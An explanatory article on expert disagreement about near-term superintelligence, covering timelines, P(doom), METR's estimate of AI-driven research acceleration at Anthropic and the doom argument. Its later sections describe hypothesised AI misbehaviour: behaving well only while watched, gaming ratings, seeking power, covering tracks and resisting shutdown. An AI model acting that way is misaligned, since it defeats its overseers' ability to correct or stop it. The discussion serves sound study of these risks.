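# Expert and Industry Views on Near-Term Superintelligence: Doom, Abundance and the Positions Between

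## What the disagreement is about

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Researchers, company leaders, forecasters and commentators disagree about whether anyone will build it in the near term (by about the end of 2030) and whether the result would be a catastrophe or a great benefit. The idea dates to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people in every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it would be the last invention humans needed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "superintelligence" in a 2014 book, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts.

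Arguments about speed mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. If this loop is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI ability. Arguments about the outcome mostly concern alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result may be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI that acts against their interests. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will come, usually given as a median year, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it. Some timelines come from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention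 into everyday use.

### AGI and superintelligence

Most timelines are for a lower milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that roughly matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Exact definitions vary considerably.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the bar for AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander sets it at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is harder because the median person cannot practise law or design a bridge. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* uses a stricter definition still, requiring an AGI to be able to carry out any cognitive task that a human can. A system could meet DeepMind's definition years before it met either of the others.

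Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone close to the ordinary meaning of the word, which is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this "top-expert-dominating AI". Genewein and colleagues require much more. Their superintelligence must reliably beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. One forecaster could therefore expect superintelligence in 2028 and another in 2040 even if they agree about what AI will be able to do and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to definitions, while acknowledging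 that real empirical disputes remain.

Because AGI is loosely defined, people disagree about whether it already exists. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates it to the first large language models, which could barely hold a conversation but could be asked to do almost anything. On this account generality is separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before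 the companies adopted the term, would reserve it for a system that learns far more from far less text. The year in a forecast is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which milestone the forecaster means.

AI in December 2026 is far ahead of people in some kinds of work and behind them in others. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that AI systems have this year found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The length of software task that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. AI is weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's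 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

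### Two questions and four views

People disagree about how soon superintelligence will come and how it will turn out, and an answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Most of them hold one of four views, each a different combination of answers.

| View | How soon? | How does it turn out? |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | Usually near, though the view does not require it | Probably extinction or permanent loss of control, if people build it with anything like present methods |
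| Abundance | Near | Probably very large gains in health, science and wealth |
| Either-way | Probably near | Depends on choices that people have still to make |
| Gradual | Not close | AI matters greatly, but its effects spread over decades; many who hold the view give no answer for superintelligence itself |

"Doom" is the common name for the position in the top row, and some who hold it reject the label.

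Two quite different positions lie between doom and abundance, but news coverage and casual argument tend to put every view on a single line and treat both as the sensible middle. People with the gradual view do not expect superintelligence any time soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this AI as "normal technology", and Genewein and colleagues describe it as the possibility that AGI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and at a pace to which societies can adapt. People with the either-way view expect superintelligence soon and cannot tell whether it will lead to doom or abundance. Calling both positions "mid-case" hides their disagreement about whether superintelligence will arrive in the next few years.

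The most pessimistic and most optimistic commentators disagree about the outcome of superintelligence, but hardly at all about whether it is coming, and their views on speed are similar. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic and thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He expects that if it comes that soon, it will probably kill everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company is aiming at superintelligence and a "glorious future".

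*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario and one of the best-known documents in the debate, contains the same split. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) first wrote an ending in which the race to build AI continues, then used roughly the same premises to write a more hopeful one in which it slows down. A reader can accept their whole account of how fast AI will progress and still not know which ending to expect.

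The two questions are separate but related, because if superintelligence arrives sooner, people have less time to work on alignment beforehand. In a related estimate, Alexander puts the probability of disaster 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. So someone who comes to expect superintelligence sooner may also have reason to think disaster more likely, even if they have learned nothing new about alignment itself.

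### What P(doom) measures

People in the debate often state their position as P(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Published figures cover nearly the whole range. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at 0% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, at more than 95%.

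These numbers are hard to compare because each speaker chooses which outcome and period to estimate. The 10–25% figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes deliberate misuse of AI by people. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss, such as AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values. That adds 24 points (30% of the remaining 80%), so his P(doom) is either 20% or 44%, depending on whether it includes those other losses. He gives no date for either number. He does not lower his figure much for the chance of a long international pause,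 because he thinks a pause mostly delays the danger, and his estimate does not count delay as a reduction in risk.

Even with the outcome and the date fixed, one number mixes the two questions. It helps to take it apart:

P(catastrophe by a date) ≈ P(superintelligence by that date) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence by that date)

The equality is only approximate. The right-hand side omits disasters that don't require superintelligence, such as an engineered pandemic planned with the help of weaker AI, and its second factor covers only catastrophes that also happen before the date. For most purposes, these corrections are small compared with the disagreement about the two factors.

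Suppose Ana thinks superintelligence is 90% likely by 2035 and, if it comes, 10% likely to end in catastrophe. Ben thinks it is 10% likely by 2035 and, if it comes, 90% likely to end in catastrophe. Both report a P(doom) of 9% (0.9 × 0.1), but they expect different futures. Ana thinks the most likely outcome is superintelligence without catastrophe, which she puts at 81% and Ben at 1%. Ben thinks the most likely outcome is no superintelligence by 2035, which he puts at 90% and Ana at 10%.

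They would also react differently to the same news. If both became certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2035, and changed their minds about nothing else, Ana's figure would rise from 9% to 10% and Ben's from 9% to 90%. If they learned instead that alignment was 90% likely to fail, Ana's would rise from 9% to 81% and Ben's would stay at 9%. So when someone gives a P(doom), it helps to ask for both factors. In the doom view, as people usually hold it, both are high. In the abundance view, the probability of superintelligence is high and the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence is low. In the either-way view, the second factor is somewhere in the middle, and in the gradual view, the first is low and the second is often not stated.

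### Other maps of the debate

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain an overwhelming military and economic lead. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work that people now do, while economies and sovereign states carry on in recognisable form.

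Consistent with the two-question grid, the dominance and extinction positions in this taxonomy largely share a forecast of pace but differ on whether the makers of a superintelligence could keep it under control. The taxonomy also considers who would be in charge if control succeeded, which the grid leaves out. A superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants may be very bad for everyone else.

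The replacement doctrine is less useful because it again combines how fast AI will advance with how well it will turn out. The short summary, *Three main views on the future of AI*, defines it as the view that AI will plateau soon and that superintelligence is not coming in the near future. Yet the full paper places Altman and Amodei under it because of their optimistic essays, while acknowledging that both predict dramatic progress within a few years. This groups them with LeCun, who expects no such progress. The scheme has no clear place for people who expect superintelligence soon and expect it to go well for nearly everyone. It comes with the caveat that its boundaries are porous and that many experts straddle them.

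Williams, a philosopher who is sceptical of short timelines, divides the question of speed into separate claims. He uses "superintelligence perspective" for the view that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, or accept both and still think that factories, hospitals and regulators will take decades to change. Each claim also includes a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale, so a sceptic may have to accept that AI is heading where its most excited observers say it is, but more slowly. None of the claims is about whether the transformation would be welcome, so the perspective is compatible with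 predictions of both doom and abundance.

### From AGI to superintelligence

A date for AGI does not settle the dates of later developments, though people often talk as though it did. In June 2026, Alexander published odds that show how far apart these dates can be. He starts with AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, for which his median year is 2034, and estimates how long each later step would take.

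| Time from AGI until... | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |

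On these odds, someone who is sure that AGI will come in 2030 should give a 50% chance that AI surpasses the top geniuses by 2034. For the stronger kind of superintelligence in the middle row, which Alexander names after Bostrom, they should give a 25% chance that it comes by 2032 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2080.

Alexander's case for a short gap is that AI in many fields went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs went from beating some professionals to beating everybody in only a few years. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the gap further. The gap could be longer because AI learns a great deal from human writing, which offers much less to learn from above the human level, and because computing power may run short. The stronger kind of superintelligence faces another obstacle because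 new technology has tended to come from many people tinkering with the previous generation, which has to spread first. Genewein and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the returns to computing power. Progress past AGI could be very fast if ability rises in proportion to computing power. If each equal step in ability instead takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, progress could be slow even while spending soars.

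Alexander's median wait for genius-level AI is shorter than his median wait for ordinary AI to fill half of knowledge-work jobs, so he thinks superhuman systems will probably exist while offices are still adopting human-level ones. The change could then seem gradual to most workers but abrupt to people inside an AI laboratory.

Alexander's numbers may already be out of date. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, and in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. On those figures, the second milestone could follow the first within months.

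## The argument that superintelligence is a few years away

The doom, abundance and either-way views mostly share one argument about speed. It has three premises:

1. AI will soon do most of the work of AI research.
2. This will speed up AI progress.
3. The speed-up will last long enough to take AI past human ability in nearly every field.

If all three are true, superintelligence probably arrives within a few years of AI taking over the research. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms, which is very important to the gradual view, would not prevent it, since the loop could run inside a handful of companies that already use their own models heavily. There is less evidence for the later steps of the argument. Researchers have measured AI's role in AI research in several ways, but there is very little data on whether an AI that excels at that research would also excel at everything else.

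### AI's growing share of AI research

The best-known measure of how close AI is to doing research alone is METR's chart of time horizons. METR times people on a large set of tasks and then has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model takes. Time horizons have been doubling every few months.

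*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on November 20 and presents new evidence on research and development (R&D). Its task set includes much longer and more open-ended work than the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in putting the task horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 weeks, which is between five and six doublings away, so if the trend holds, models will reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028. Some people expect this sooner. The writer Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a common argument that the planning and error-correction needed for a task of several weeks should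 also be enough for one of several months.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as that task's exact difficulty, although some people fail and some tasks have only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every task equally changes all the horizons by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if, say, METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

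A bigger worry is that the tasks may not resemble research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he inferred from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, he inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Critics have answered that the capability index he used for the conversion is a poor guide to task length, that impossible tasks distort the comparison, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic has released too little detail to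 check that last point. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an actual laboratory.

One likely cause of the gap is that AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best when a computer can check the answer. Tests can check code, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good. Newsroom America reports that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If AI can run every experiment but cannot tell which ones are worth running, the speed of research will still depend on people.

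Some evidence suggests that this weakness is shrinking, at least in coding. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments, though only on tasks with checkable answers. However, models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff could use.

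Estimates of how much AI already helps the people who build it differ by a factor of about ten. METR's controlled study of software developers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR (2026) considers that a probable lower bound, because the study missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, as well as the most active AI users. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates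 the real gain.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems because it starts from the pace of progress instead of asking people how productive they feel. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

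The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
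| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the bottom row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR finds that AI helps people do research much faster but does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company told METR of "signs of life".

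Part of the acceleration may have been a single jump, which matters for forecasting because a jump need not happen again. In late 2025 and 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a family of models larger than their predecessors. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart to allow for a jump when Mythos appeared, and the data then fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump with no acceleration, though the public models alone could support that reading.

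Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and reasons for the 80% figure, so readers cannot check them. The published figures cover only well-specified tasks, on benchmarks that the best models have begun to max out. METR lists reasons the true acceleration might be higher or lower than its estimate, including that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

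Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when the pace of progress roughly doubles and AI could plausibly be the cause. The company warned in its stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have passed an early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment.

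### The feedback loop

If AI takes over most AI research, better AI will do that research faster. But each further improvement will also take more research, because people and machines tend to find the easy ideas first. Progress will accelerate only if the speed of research rises faster than the difficulty.

A simple model makes this exact. Measure AI's ability by how much research work it can do in a month on a fixed stock of chips, and suppose that ability grows as cumulative research input (all the research anyone has done so far) raised to a power r:

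ability ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

To double ability, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But AI supplies the labour and is now twice as able, so it gets through research twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the time for each doubling, relative to the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1, so each doubling comes sooner than the last, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

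| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 24.6 years |

Small differences in r lead to large differences in dates. With r at 1.25, the formula, taken literally, gives infinite ability after a little under eight years. That is impossible, so the model can only describe growth before some physical limit takes over.

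The formula already accounts for the objection that ideas get harder to find, through the value of r. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much new research as the last, and progress still does not slow. The objection holds only if the research needed more than doubles each time.

Even then the starting speed matters. If automation cut the first doubling to three months, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take about six years, roughly as long as at r = 1.25 with a first doubling of 12 months. Someone can therefore reject the classic intelligence explosion, with its ever-shorter doublings, and still expect enormous change within a decade.

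Little is known about the value of r for today's leading models. Estimating it requires knowing how much research a company has put in and how much its algorithms have improved as a result, which companies keep closely guarded. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic and found no strong diminishing returns, as Mowshowitz notes, but the details are redacted. The doubled pace doesn't show whether r is above 1 either, because adding a great deal of AI labour to a human team speeds up progress at any value of r. The test comes later, when AI does most of the work and only its own improvement can raise the pace further. If progress kept accelerating at that stage, with the supply of chips growing no faster than before, r would have to be above 1.

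Lifland and colleagues use a toy model by Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms can keep the acceleration going without more chips. This means r is greater than 1 in the formula above.

### Computing power for experiments

The formula leaves out the chips researchers need to train and run models when they test ideas. If AI makes research labour cheap while chips stay scarce, ideas will accumulate faster than researchers can test them. This computing-bottleneck objection is probably the most serious challenge to the claim that automated research would keep speeding itself up.

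Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the supply of chips stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so a company would need nine times as much labour to triple the rate. The ratio in the feedback formula then becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r = 1.25, the first three doublings would take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months, so a loop that would speed up without the limit on chips slows down.

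Her model may still overstate how much labour can contribute, because in it enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If some experiments need a large training run however clever the researcher is, extra labour eventually adds nothing.

One reply is that companies keep adding chips, although how fast they can do so depends on factories and power stations that AI researchers cannot speed up by writing better code. Another is that AI might use the chips better, because a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from each one, and fewer bugs mean fewer wasted runs.

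Cotra's own reply is that a large acceleration has already happened despite the bottleneck. She works backwards from METR's estimate. Overall ability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and training compute did not start growing faster, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, which she puts at two to three times. Squaring that gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times, and she raises her guess to about ten because researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster. A tenfold speed-up in this sense, as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read, type and talk ten times faster, would help more than having ten times the staff.

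That fits the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. It is weak confirmation, though, because one figure is a redacted estimate and the other is an informal self-report. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

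METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for training runs, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If he is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration, and progress depends more on the supply of chips than METR's 80% figure suggests. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips would limit progress more as AI labour grew, so its absence now is only modest evidence about 2028.

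Before this evidence existed, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold speed-up was in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. This meant effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a sharp speed-up in the supply of physical compute was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

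The survey also asked what would change participants' minds. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. AI winning at day-long research tasks would not have changed either group's views much, because many of them already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These medians could easily have been different, because the survey had only 18 participants and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling at one company over one year, would not meet the survey's threshold but would be much of the way to it.

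### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed public attempt to date the steps in this argument. It simulates AI development in three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste (the judgment about which experiments to run), and then the improved AI helps develop still better AI. The forecasts are conditional on companies moving as fast as they technically can, with no government or company slowing development.

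The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project has three methods for estimating when this will happen. They extrapolate METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers. The group trusts the uplift method most. The simple version of that method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes the result doubles at regular intervals.

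In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the project estimated current uplift at 2 times and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 times, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. That quantity would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Starting from the uplift of 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported in April, it would take 13 months. Starting from 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, it would take nearly four years. The date therefore depends heavily on current uplift, which researchers still cannot measure well.

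For the second stage, the forecasters estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. They also estimate that a top human researcher gets about four times as much out of the same experiments as a typical one. In the third stage, the model calculates how automation changes the pace of progress and when AI reaches later milestones. An August revision to the model made very fast take-offs less likely by including the time needed to train a new AI before anyone benefits from a new algorithm.

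The equations matter less than the numbers that go into them, and many of those are judgment. Among them are:

- current uplift and how fast it is growing;
- the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder;
- the rate at which research taste improves;
- the weight each forecaster gives to the three dating methods;
- each forecaster's final adjustment for whatever the model leaves out.

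For example, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite time horizon would be enough. The three dating methods gave similar answers in August, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for a little more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

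The model then performed badly against METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and also extrapolated several trends directly. The filtered model's median date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is February 2027, or later if they also require a slower pace in May 2026. Their simplest extrapolation of research taste gives the second half of 2027, and extrapolating self-reported productivity gives the middle of 2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

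All of those dates are for an AI that excels at AI research. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence cannot support the further step to superintelligence, and he seems right. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes more AI research, so faster research brings both milestones closer. People with longer timelines usually dispute this. They think progress in other fields depends on things outside a laboratory's control, such as data on how experts do their work, so a doubled pace of AI research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. The superforecasters in the 2025 survey were similarly split on whether even a threefold acceleration would imply AGI.

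The reply is that learning from little data is itself a research problem. People become good lawyers or surgeons after seeing far fewer examples than an AI needs, so better learning methods must be possible, and a superhuman AI researcher would be well placed to look for them. This is plausible, but no measurement comparable to METR's supports it. Better learning methods also would not remove real-world delays. Testing whether a treatment prevents relapse after five years takes five years, unless someone finds an earlier sign that predicts the result.

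The forecasters adjust for some of this by hand. Eli Lifland thinks that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines a bit, especially if AI cannot rely on data generated by other AIs. Brendan Halstead gives a 25% chance that hidden bottlenecks will make the step from automated coding to AI that beats top experts take at least six months. Both also adjust in the other direction, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production, which would loosen the computing bottleneck.

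## The view that superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe

The best-known case for catastrophe is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for about two decades. They argue that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. That could be true even if superintelligence were fifty years away, although they think it is probably much closer. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they and their colleagues were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it took two decades.

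The argument has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend.
2. Most goals, if a system far more capable than people pursues them, conflict with human survival.
3. People could not stop such a system.
4. There may be no second try.

### Does training produce the intended goals?

Engineers create a modern AI by writing a training program, rather than by writing the AI's behaviour line by line. The program makes a very long series of small adjustments to billions of numbers, in whatever direction improves the AI's score. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and nobody can yet confidently read an AI's goals from them. Soares, interviewed by Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted".

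Training selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company rewards an AI for answers that users rate as helpful. An AI that cares about the users would score well, but so would one that cares only about ratings, or one that cares about something unrelated and has worked out that good ratings keep it in service. The company could not tell these AIs apart until they had an option they lacked in training, such as a way to change the ratings directly.

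The book's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but it made people like sugar and sex rather than want to spread their genes. For most of history, those tastes had much the same effect. Then people invented artificial sweeteners, which are sweet but provide little or no energy, and contraception, which allows sex without reproduction.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Natural selection could act only on genes and had no control over what each person learned during life, whereas developers can reward particular behaviour millions of times, test the result and train again. Critics also point out that today's chatbots understand human values well and mostly behave decently. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it, and that an AI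 with other goals would also behave well if it knew its developers were watching. The reply is fair, but it makes the premise difficult to test, because good behaviour is then very weak evidence against it. The most informative cases are those in which an AI finds an option its developers did not foresee.

A narrower argument does not depend on evolution. Companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to get as much reward as possible. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano warned that this training could lead them to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that merely correlated with reward during training. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

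### Would the wrong goals be deadly?

An unintended goal could be dangerous even if it seems harmless, such as proving as many theorems as possible. An AI with almost any goal can achieve more with more computing power, energy and money, and it will usually achieve nothing if people switch it off or replace its goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Humans might interfere with a system far more capable than they are, and they would also be using land and energy that it could use. It could wipe them out without hating them, as people have wiped out many species just by building on the land where those species lived.

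The word "most" matters in this premise because Yudkowsky and Soares think only a tiny share of the goals an AI could end up with would leave billions of people alive and free. They conclude that if training misses its target, the AI is unlikely to end up with one of those goals by luck.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is skill at reaching goals and does not include a desire for power. He argues that humans often want to dominate one another because they evolved in competition, and a machine designed by engineers has no such history. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence and goals are separate, which is why they don't expect a clever machine to become kind. Their argument does not require an urge to dominate. The theorem-prover would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot prove theorems while off.

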